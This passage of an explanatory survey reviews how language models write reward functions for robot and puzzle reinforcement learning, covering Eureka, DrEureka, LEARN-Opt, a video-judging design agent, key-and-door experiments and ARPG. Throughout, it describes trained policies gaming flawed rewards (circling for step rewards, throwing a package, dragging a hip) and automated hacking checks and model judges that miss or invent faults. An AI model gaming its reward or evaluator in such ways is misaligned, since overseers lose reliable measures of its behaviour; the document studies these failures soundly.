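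The expert's reward also omits pouring. It rewards the hands for being near the two handles and the spout for being near the bucket. When Ma and colleagues started the search from this reward, the success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. The revised code uses the same components with different weights. The policy got better at bringing the spout to the bucket, but neither the score nor either reward measures whether any water goes in.

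In the door tasks, the score seems more reliable than the description. According to its description, DoorOpenInward requires "a opened door to be closed". But a policy counts as successful when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which fits the task's name and presumably means that the doors are open. GPT-4 might have worked out the intended goal from the name. Even if some of its drafts had followed the description literally, the policies trained on them would have scored badly and the search would have dropped those drafts. The score can therefore correct an error in the description, provided it doesn't contain the same error.

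Selection is very effective against errors that lower the score. Ma and colleagues point out that the chance of every draft in a round crashing falls exponentially with the number of drafts, and 16 drafts always included at least one that ran. But more drafts also make it more likely that at least one contains an error that raises the score. Suppose a needed safety term slows the robot down, and GPT-4 includes it in 90% of its drafts. The chance that all 16 drafts include it is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. In the other 81% of rounds, at least one draft lacks the term. If the drafts are otherwise equally good, a draft without the term is selected, and the next round's revisions start from it. Selection therefore amplifies an error in 10% of drafts into the usual outcome, and the effect gets worse as the number of drafts grows.

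### A person in place of the score

Ma and colleagues also tried the humanoid running task without its score for forward movement. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward, a person watched the resulting policy, and the person's remarks replaced the training statistics.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs. The next policy alternated its legs but waddled with its torso close to the ground. GPT-4 then added a penalty for a low torso, and the robot hopped forward on one foot. All three gaits move the robot forward, so a score for forward movement distinguishes them from running only by speed.

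The next revision, meant to stop the hopping, silently dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to put it back. Ma and colleagues kept the feedback as colloquial as possible so that giving it would require no expertise, but this request was about the reward function, not the robot's gait. Someone who only watched the videos could have missed the deletion until the duck walk came back. Eureka normally keeps only the latest reward in the prompt, so once a term has been dropped, GPT-4 has no copy of it.

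Finally, 20 students who had not worked on the project watched two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with human feedback and one of the best policy from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although it ran somewhat slower. The study was small and compared only one pair of policies, but the fitness score would have ranked them the other way round, so a search that relied on it would have discarded the policy most students preferred.

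### DrEureka: the omission reaches a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to physical robots, where an ugly gait that is harmless in simulation can cause serious problems. Its main test required the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run forward at 2 metres per second. The policy was trained entirely in simulation and then controlled the real robot on a five-metre track.

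They explain why Eureka is badly suited to this. A simulated robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque. The score in this task depended only on the forward speed v, and gave each step

e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25)

which is 1 at exactly 2 metres per second and falls off on either side.

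Their remedy was to add a safety instruction to the description. The plain version asked only for a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. The longer version also said that the policy would run on a real robot and should be as steady as possible, that the torso should stay level at a height of about 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and keep within the limits of their joints. The appendix compares the two resulting rewards:

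| | Plain description | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward code measures | Speed, jerky actions, body rotation | Speed, torso height, level posture, joint limits, jerky actions |
| How it combines the terms | Adds them | Multiplies them |
| Speed in simulation (m/s) | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| Speed on the real robot (m/s) | 0.0 | 1.21 |

With the plain description, the simulated robot learned to run with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

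The fitness score ranks these two rewards in the wrong order. A policy running steadily at 1.83 metres per second earns 0.89 per step, and one running at 1.70 earns 0.70. If both rewards had appeared in the same round of a search, the search would have kept the one whose policy can't walk.

GPT-4 added two safety penalties to the failing reward, for jerky actions and body rotation, although the plain description mentions neither. For the delivery robot, an unrequested penalty happened to protect the manager from the effects of a bad description. Here the unrequested penalties did not address the problem, because neither concerns torso height or which parts of the robot touch the floor.

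How the code combines its terms probably matters too. If the terms are added, a policy can make up for a fault by going faster. Under the safety instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies them, so at any speed a torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the whole reward by 39%, and a joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero.

The paper's headline figures for the real robot are higher, at 1.66 metres per second on average and 1.83 for the best configuration. (The second figure matches the failing reward's speed in simulation only by coincidence.) Those policies were trained in a simulator that varied the friction, the robot's mass, the strength of its motors and other physical quantities, within ranges that GPT-4 had chosen, so that they would cope with unfamiliar conditions. The difference between 1.66 and Eureka's 0.0 therefore reflects both the reward and the randomised physics. In the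 appendix's comparison, neither policy had randomised physics, and the robot, simulator and learning algorithm were the same. Only the task description and the resulting reward code differed. The safety instruction therefore raised the real robot's speed from 0.0 to 1.21, and randomised physics accounted for the rest of the increase to 1.66.

The comparison covers only one reward program on each side, trained with three random seeds, and another search from the same description might have produced a better or worse program. Someone also had to know what to put in the instruction, including a torso height in metres. Ma and colleagues repaired an omission in the description by having a person fill it in. They did not change the score, so the search could still favour programs without the safety terms. GPT-4 kept including those terms because the instruction was part of the prompt in every round.

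They did adjust the score for a second task, in which a robot hand had to rotate a cube. The simulator sometimes reported extreme, false rotation speeds. They capped the score at 0.25 radians per second so that a policy could gain nothing by producing these readings, but this kind of fix only works for a flaw that someone already knows about.

### LEARN-Opt: a score derived from the description

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the language model write the score as well as the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and its task, without source code or a human-written score.

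In LEARN-Opt, the language model first writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. The model then reasons about what good behaviour in the task would look like and proposes a way to measure it. It writes one function that computes this measurement from the recorded states and actions, and another that ranks the candidates. The paper calls this pair of functions an analyser. The system builds three analysers, which vote in each round on which reward program to keep and refine.

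Voting helps if the analysers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three analysers picks a bad candidate 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the vote goes wrong when at least two of them do. The probability of a wrong vote is then 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, so voting halves the error rate. But if all three misread the description in the same way, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and the extra analysers add nothing. In LEARN-Opt, the same model writes the analysers and the reward code from the same description. If the manager types "deliver fast", the model may well write a reward and three analysers that all count deliveries, and all three analysers would then approve the reckless robot.

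A score written by a person can also leave out the same thing as the reward, as the kettle task shows. But that person usually knows something about the task that the description doesn't include. LEARN-Opt's check lacks anything missing from the description, unless the language model happens to supply it.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with a newer version of Eureka on five tasks from the Eureka paper. They ran each system ten times per task with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and graded the final rewards with their own measures. Eureka had used these measures throughout its search, but LEARN-Opt performed comparably without access to them. Its best rewards beat the simulator's original ones on three tasks, including a cabinet task where Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka's best rewards did slightly better on the other two, though most of the differences were too small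 to be sure of.

The average reward from either system, however, did worse than the original on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run such a system many times and keep the best result. But they identified the best of their own ten runs with the outside measures, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. A user without such measures would have to choose the best run some other way.

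The five tasks are also hard to misread. The description "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" nearly states the outside measure, which was average forward speed. The humanoid was measured the same way, so a policy that moved it forward quickly in squat jumps would have passed. The experiment shows that a language model can recover an obvious measure from a clear description, but it provides little evidence about descriptions that omit something important.

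### The Reward Design Agent: a model that watches the robot

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to evaluate videos of trained policies, which contain information that is in neither the task description nor the reward code. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, each with a term for every subtask. After training, it scores each policy's video from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score in words. The method keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses these explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

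Lee and colleagues measured whether a policy met the benchmark's own test (success) separately from whether its behaviour matched the instruction (alignment). The test could be, for example, whether an object was close enough to its target. To measure alignment, they gave GPT-4.1 the instruction and five videos of each policy, and it rated each video four times on a five-point scale. They averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

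| | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| **12 tabletop tasks** | | |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Expert-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| **4 humanoid tasks** | | |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Expert-written reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two systems performed similarly on the tabletop tasks. On the longer humanoid tasks they succeeded about equally often, but Eureka's policies more often did so in ways the instruction ruled out. One instruction told the robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's policy threw the package instead. Both systems used the same instruction and the same underlying model, so the error did not come from the description. Eureka's feedback was numerical, and throwing the package can produce the same success rate as pushing it.

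The Reward Design Agent's early attempts at this task weren't much better. Its policy soon reached the goal every time, but alignment was only 0.30 because the robot pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and wrote that the robot had not made firm contact with both hands. It then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by a measure of contact from whichever hand was touching less, so pushing with the torso no longer earned any reward for progress. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the following rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the expert's reward. Selecting only on success would have given no reason to continue the search after the policy first reached the goal every time.

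Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a charger-plugging task. Starting each round from the previous round's best policy raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the video analysis produced most of the gain, raising alignment to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised alignment only slightly, to 0.84, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

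The alignment figures are only as reliable as GPT-4.1's ratings. GPT-5 selected the rewards, so using GPT-4.1 to rate the results is better than having GPT-5 grade its own choices. But both models come from OpenAI, and both judged the same kind of simulated video against the same instruction. If both tend to miss a particular fault, the search can favour rewards that produce it, and the final ratings will not show it. The paper's main text reports no comparison with human ratings, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such models are imperfect at fine visual detail.

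Some faults don't show on video. A model checking video of the simulated Go1 would probably have detected a hip dragging on the floor, but it could easily have missed motors running beyond what the real ones can withstand.

The judge also compares the behaviour with the instruction, not with what the person wanted. The humanoid benchmark had no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own and took care to capture the intended behaviour. They described the package task in terms of contact and pushing, so the judge had a reason to mark down a throw. If the instruction had said only "move the package to the goal", a throw would have satisfied it.

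## Key-and-door puzzles: tracing failures to the reward code

A search like Eureka's drops reward programs that train badly, so nobody has to find out what was wrong with them. Wang and colleagues tried to diagnose such programs, mostly using small grid puzzles, which a policy either finishes or doesn't. They also tested their method on four simulated robots to see where it stopped working.

In DoorKey, the policy must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The 8×8 version has two rooms that together form a square six tiles wide, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). The puzzle's official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the built-in reward as 0 for failure and

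1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

for success. The task in Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* is to pick up a ball behind a locked door, which first means finding the key in another room.

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards to add to the built-in one. In the one-shot condition, they trained on the first program it wrote. In the refined condition, Haiku could revise the program up to three times, each time after seeing the results of a short trial and any warnings from a set of automatic checks. They ran each condition ten times and measured how often the policy finished in its last 100 episodes:

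| Puzzle | Built-in reward only | One-shot | Refined | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The 58.3% on DoorKey is an average of ten results with a standard deviation of 47 points, close to the maximum of about 50 for ten success rates with that average. Most of the programs must therefore have produced policies that nearly always or nearly never finished, so the average is not typical of any one program.

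On LavaGap, where the policy has to get past lava to reach a goal, training with one-shot reward code did much worse than training on the built-in reward alone. The built-in reward was already enough to learn from, so extra terms had little to add and could mislead the policy. On FourRooms, even the human-written reward lowered the success rate.

### Paying for every step

Wang and colleagues use the term "reward flooding" for one of the most damaging errors, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. The policy learned to walk in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. Fifty steps forward add up to a reward of 1, which is more than the built-in reward ever gives for success, and reaching the goal ends the episode, so the policy can't collect any more step rewards.

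Another program gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. In its trial, the policy finished 29% of the time. Haiku removed the holding reward and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, and the policy finished 67% of the time in the next trial. After two more revisions and a full training run, it finished 99% of the time. Because each revision changed several things, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from removing the holding reward.

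Flooding is easy to detect before training if there are recordings to test the code on. CARD, one of 14 systems reimplemented in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks whether a new program ranks the successes above the failures. The 0.02 program would probably fail this check, because it gives less than 1.4 to a success with 20 forward steps and 4 to a failure with 200. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related measure, which compares a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's preferences. This measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

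Haiku also misread the puzzles' interface. The reward code receives each action as a number, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for moving forward. Some programs assigned the wrong meanings to these numbers, and some looked up information that the puzzle doesn't supply. Wang and colleagues then wrote a prompt that listed all seven action codes and every available piece of information. Under that prompt, their automatic check found no invalid action numbers and no made-up fields in any of the programs they evaluated. (If the check only looks for numbers outside 0 to 6, a program that treats 0 as "forward" would still pass.)

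These errors appeared in the code, but a better description removed them. A reviewer who assigns each error to the stage where it becomes visible would attribute them to the language model, even though the easiest fix was to explain in the description what the numbers meant.

More information did not always help, though. The puzzles can supply a line of text about each event, such as a door opening. When Wang and colleagues removed this text from both the prompt and the puzzle, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five runs, while DoorKey hardly changed. Judging from the generated code, the event text appears to have led Haiku to write rules that were too specific. But the two conditions used separately written programs and the results varied widely, so chance could account for much of the difference.

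### How much depends on which program the model writes

If the same description produces a good program one time and a useless one the next, how much of the variation in the final result comes from the program and how much from chance in training? Wang and colleagues took five reward programs and five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run, and trained a policy on each of the 25 combinations. They estimated the variance due to the program as

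(M_program − M_residual) / 5

Here M_program is five times the variance of the five programs' average results, and M_residual measures the variation that remains after accounting for each program's average and each seed's average. A negative estimate counts as zero. The same formula, with the roles exchanged, gives the variance due to the seed. The shares came out as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

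| Task | Program | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey, the program accounted for almost all of the variation in results, an estimated 96%. In a separate test, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 points when only the seed changed and 47.5 points when only the program changed. The estimates in the other rows are much less certain. The program's share on KeyCorridor could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Hopper's estimate is only 7%, but its interval is just a few points away from DoorKey's.

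Results can vary just as widely between programs outside grid puzzles. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task where eight programs all ran but led to success rates from 0% to 89%. This example doesn't separate the effect of the program from luck in training.

The 96% share also reflects Haiku as much as the puzzle. When DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote ten first drafts for DoorKey from the fuller prompt, the policies finished 99.5% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, leaving hardly any variation to divide up. The 25 combinations all used the same task description, so the shares don't measure how much harm a bad description does.

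The residual contains both unexplained noise and interaction, meaning effects that depend on a particular combination. With only one policy per combination, an experimenter can't separate the two. This matters because compounding is an interaction. In the delivery robot example, the manager understated the collision penalty and the code counted deliveries twice. Neither error alone reduced performance, but together they reduced it by 9.5. Suppose an experimenter ran all four combinations of right and wrong description with right and wrong code, and applied the formula above with 2 in place of 5. All three M values would be 22.6. The estimated contributions of the description and the code would both be zero, and the residual would account for everything.

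Varying the seed also tests only a narrow part of the training stage. Booth and colleagues varied the learning algorithm and its settings in the world where a creature has to drink before it can eat. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how many steps the creature spent fed during training, then compared the rankings under different settings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. For most pairs of learning algorithms, tested on a smaller set of 107 rewards, the rankings agreed no better.

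Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each ranking was based on ten runs per reward. But Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases many more times. One reward function gives 0.1 when the creature is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, creatures trained with it averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps with a discount of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount of 0.8. It makes little sense to ask whether the code or the training caused the bad runs, because the same code worked much better with a different discount.

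### A warning that could never switch off

Wang and colleagues' refinement loop included an automatic check for reward hacking. If a policy averaged more than 0.5 reward per episode but finished less than 20% of the time, the loop added a warning to Haiku's next prompt that hacking had been detected. This rule makes sense for the policy that walked in circles.

The same loop was then used on two simulated running robots, Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Running has no finish line, so the simulator's success flag is always false and the success rate is always zero. HalfCheetah earned about 2,000 per episode. Both conditions for the warning therefore held in every round, whatever the robot did, and Haiku responded to the repeated warnings by removing useful terms from its reward code. The error came from the report meant to help correct errors. The task description had not changed, and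 the first draft of the code may have been fine.

Wang and colleagues traced the cause and replaced the rule with one that checks whether the total reward is falling or has stalled. The false warnings stopped. Average returns, however, changed less than one might expect:

| Robot | One-shot | Refined with false warnings | Refined with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
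| Hopper | 485 | 525 | 472 |

On Hopper, the loop with the false warnings has the highest average of the three, but the standard deviations run from about 100 to 700, so none of these differences means much. The experiment clearly shows how the loop created an error, but not how much the error hurt performance. The Hopper policy mainly needed more training. It reached 882 with the ordinary reward and 1,600 training episodes, the total number that refinement could use.

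The hacking rule can also misclassify policies in the puzzles. If a program gives 0.5 for getting the key and 0.5 for opening the door, a policy that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal gets a reward of about 1 with a success rate near zero. The rule puts this policy in the same category as the one that walks in circles, even though it has learned most of the task.

A test on KeyCorridor gives only weak evidence about the effect of the hacking rule. With three runs per condition, success rose from 71% to 100% when the hacking rule was removed. But it fell to 18% when a different rule was removed, and that rule could not have affected the results because it needed trials of more than 1,000 episodes and these had 500. Two versions of the system that were the same in practice therefore differed by 53 points, which is more than the 29-point gain seen without the hacking rule.

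A more sophisticated evaluator can fail in the same way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, during testing, a model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to judge. The researchers noticed only when people looked at the videos, which they then rendered again. Some outcomes aren't visible from any angle. In a simulated care task, one policy scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

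### Refinement compared with a better first prompt

The DoorKey result rose from 58.3% in the one-shot condition to 97.6% with refinement, which suggests that refinement repairs most bad reward code. The extra attempts may not explain the whole gain, because the prompts in the refined condition also contained the trial results, the warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, such as giving a reward for every step.

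Wang and colleagues removed the warnings first, then the list as well. Success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor without the warnings, and fell to 68.6% and 11.5% without either. On KeyCorridor, at least, most of the benefit came from the list, which is the same in every round and could have gone into the first prompt.

So they put it there, along with the full description of the interface, and tested three models. Both runs in each pair used the same seed and started from the same reward program. In one run the policy trained on that program directly, and in the other the model refined the program first.

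| Model | Puzzle | First program | Refined | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
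| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for testing six at once. On KeyCorridor, Haiku did slightly worse after refinement.

This doesn't prove that refinement is useless. Opus 5, a larger Anthropic model, improved on KeyCorridor in four of its ten pairs and tied in the other six. The test calculates how often random plus and minus signs on the differences would give a result at least as extreme. Four nonzero differences allow only 16 arrangements of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Multiplying by six for the six comparisons gives the paper's figure of 0.75, so four improvements and six ties could not have been statistically significant, however large the improvements were.

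It seems safer to conclude that much of refinement's apparent benefit came from information missing from the first prompt. Simply choosing among drafts also did well. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two programs, kept the better one, had Haiku write two revisions without any warnings, and kept the best of the four. This used the same budget of four requests and 4,500 training episodes. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, both somewhat above the refined results for Haiku in the table, though again the differences could be due to chance.

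*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* supports the same conclusion on a wider range of robot tasks. It tested 30 features of such systems and found a clear benefit from only four, including summarising the feedback and showing the model its last few exchanges. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The paper suggests this may be because most reward programs are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. If so, later revisions may well fail to add a term missing from the first program.

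### People make the same mistake

People also write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving all described adjusting their reward functions by hand until the car drove acceptably.

Booth and colleagues observed this in a study of 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, who all had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the hungry and thirsty creature, and earned a bonus if the result ranked in the top ten. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

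One expert chose rewards of −1 when the creature is hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it is only hungry, −0.35 when it is only thirsty and 1 when it is neither. These values reasonably rank how well the creature is doing, but they make drinking forever the best policy. The creature receives 0.3 at every step it stays by the water, and if it leaves to find food, it may get thirsty on the way and lose 1 at every step of the walk back.

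This is also reward flooding, but here a person wrote the reward. In the study, 83% of the experts judged each situation on its own in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) added rewards for intermediate states, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for being fed.

Testing did not reliably expose the problem. A correct policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The locations changed at random between training runs, but there were 12 layouts and the experts tried an average of about four reward functions each, so many of them may never have seen their reward fail.

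Further revision could also make things worse. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms but submitted another that scored about 1,000. This is a strict test, since the experts were tuning for an algorithm of their own choice, and the rejected reward might have done worse with that algorithm.

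Booth and colleagues' finding that 53% of experts wrote rewards that failed in at least one layout isn't directly comparable with Haiku's success rates. They calculated the best policy for each reward, so their figure measures errors in the reward alone. Wang and colleagues measured trained policies, which can also fail because training went badly. In their tests, human-written rewards did better than Haiku's first drafts on DoorKey and about the same on KeyCorridor.

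Wang and colleagues could add a warning about repeatedly collectable rewards to Haiku's prompt, but it is less clear that a warning would be enough for people. One of Booth and colleagues' experts said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the creature would stay at the water and collect it. The same expert then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and with food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay at the water.

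## An automated robot-training pipeline: success counted at each stage

In the key-and-door puzzles, the language model wrote only the reward. People had already decided what the policy could observe, which actions it could take and when an episode ended. In ARPG, the system presented in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, language models write all four from a description of the task and a file about the robot. Together with the simulator's physics, these four parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem. The paper also counts how many attempts get through each stage.

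### From a sentence to a reward

ARPG runs a fixed sequence of GPT-5.2 instances, each with its own job and each building on what the earlier ones wrote. The paper's simplified example is the request "make the humanoid walk forward without falling", though its main tests used a more detailed description. One instance picks out the figures that define the task: an episode lasts 16 seconds, forward means along the simulator's x-axis, and the robot has fallen if its base drops below 0.6 metres. Another summarises the robot's joints and motors. Later instances state the objective, list the quantities needed to measure it, add physical constraints and put everything into equations. The last one settles the observations, the actions and the reward, which at each step is

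v − a × heading error − b × tilt − c × (sideways distance + sideways speed) − d × fallen

Here v is the forward speed, and "fallen" is 1 when the height is below 0.6 metres and 0 otherwise. Further instances of the language model turn the formulation into code for Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots. If the code crashes, it goes through up to five rounds of revision.

The published example leaves the weights a to d as symbols, but training requires numbers. If all four are 1, a robot that walks upright and straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second, one metre to the side of its line, receives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 per step, or −480 over an episode of 960 steps. Each term in the reward is sensible, but with these weights a robot that falls over in the first second scores higher, because the episode ends before it accumulates much penalty.

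### Three measures

The paper reports ten runs of each system per task and counts correct formulations, programs that ran without errors, and policies that succeeded. A humanoid policy succeeds if, in at least 16 of 20 test episodes, the robot stays up for 16 seconds, averages 0.5 metres per second, and keeps roughly upright and facing forward. A robot that hops could meet these criteria. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in which nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling humanoids exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural.

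The table gives the three counts in order (correct, ran, succeeded), each out of ten. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Task | ARPG (GPT-5.2) | Codex (GPT-5.2) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 10, 9, 9 | 4, 8, 4 | 0, 9, 0 |
| Humanoid (two-legged walking) | 9, 7, 4 | 1, 5, 1 | 0, 9, 0 |
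| Reach (move a gripper to a target) | 9, 9, 9 | 4, 3, 2 | 5, 10, 3 |
| Lift (pick up an object) | 10, 9, 4 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

On Humanoid, Claude Code scored 0.0 for formulation, 0.9 for running code and 0.0 for successful policies. Across all five tasks, Claude Code's programs ran in 47 of 50 attempts and Codex's in 28, yet each system produced 13 successful policies. ARPG's programs ran in 44 attempts and produced 36 successful policies. Whether the code runs is therefore a poor indicator of whether the system interpreted the task correctly.

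Li and colleagues call checking whether a generated training environment runs the weakest test of it. They cite two systems, GenSim2 and RoboGen, whose simple tasks both ran 94% of the time. A robot could solve those tasks at rates of 78% for GenSim2 and 58% for RoboGen.

Codex is the fairer comparison for ARPG because both used GPT-5.2. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Sonnet 4.6 is a current model, and newer ones might do much better. Li and colleagues describe a system for writing robot-control programs that they tested on a nut-assembly task. Its success rate was 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 98% with Opus 5, using the same robot interface and test protocol.

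### What was wrong with the code that ran

One of Claude Code's humanoid rewards has these positive terms:

3.5 × tanh(v) × upright × heading + 1.0 × upright + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the speed v increases. If the other three quantities also run from 0 to 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 per step. A beginner that lurches forward at 0.5 metres per second, with upright and heading at 0.5 and height at 1, earns about 1.8, before penalties for hopping and other instability. Walking well at that speed earns about 3.9, so the best policy under this reward does walk. But training starts from a policy that can barely stand, and until it learns to walk well, it can earn more by standing still than by lurching forward.

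Codex wrote a program for a humanoid robot that ended the episode if the robot's base dropped below 0.85 metres or any part other than a foot pressed on something with more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Catching itself with a hand or crouching below that height to regain its balance therefore counts as failure, so the policy gets little chance to learn how to recover.

In some of Codex's programs for Ant, each part looked reasonable on its own. The observations gave speed relative to the robot's own body, while the reward was for speed along the simulator's x-axis, and nothing specified how to convert one to the other. If the code treats body-relative speed as speed along the x-axis, a robot walking in circles earns as much for forward progress as one walking in a straight line.

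These diagnoses may be incomplete, because they come from reading the code of failed runs, not from correcting one fault and training again. Multiplying terms, as Claude Code did, doesn't always make a reward fail, since the DrEureka reward that got a real quadruped walking also multiplied its terms. But the paper's checklist for a correct humanoid formulation has 12 items, and a reward fails if forward progress counts only through such conditions. Claude Code's score of 0.0 means that every formulation failed at least one item, which doesn't show that the model lacked basic information about walking.

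### The product rule

*LLMs as MDP Designers* models success as

P(success) = P(correct formulation) × P(successful implementation, given a correct formulation)

The first factor is itself a product, with one term for each part of the formulation, because each part has to be right given the parts before it. This rule multiplies chances of success, as older product rules for human organisations do, whereas the bound for the delivery robot added the sizes of errors.

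For Lift, all ten formulations were correct and nine programs ran. If a successful implementation means code that runs, the rule predicts a success rate of 0.9, but the actual rate was 0.4. For Humanoid, nine formulations were correct and seven programs ran, so six or seven runs had both, but only four succeeded. The rule fits the other three tasks exactly. Therefore, seven or eight of ARPG's 14 failures in 50 runs happened in training, after the formulation was correct and the code ran, and the rule has no term for training.

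The rule could be fixed by adding a third factor, the chance that training succeeds given a correct formulation and running code. For Lift that chance was 4/9. Counting an implementation as successful only if its policy succeeds would be less useful, because the rule would then hold for any system and predict nothing.

The paper attributes many of these training failures to badly balanced reward weights and mismatched coordinate frames. Badly balanced weights are an error in the reward code, so some of these failures began before training.

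ARPG's predecessor had the same problem. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) tested it on a simplified wireless network in which one of four users transmits at a time and the best policy is to pick the user with the fastest connection at that moment. All 20 formulations were correct and all 20 programs ran, but only nine policies succeeded. The stage that fails most often depends on the task, though. In an inventory-management task, 68% of the failures across all the systems tested had a correct formulation but code that didn't run.

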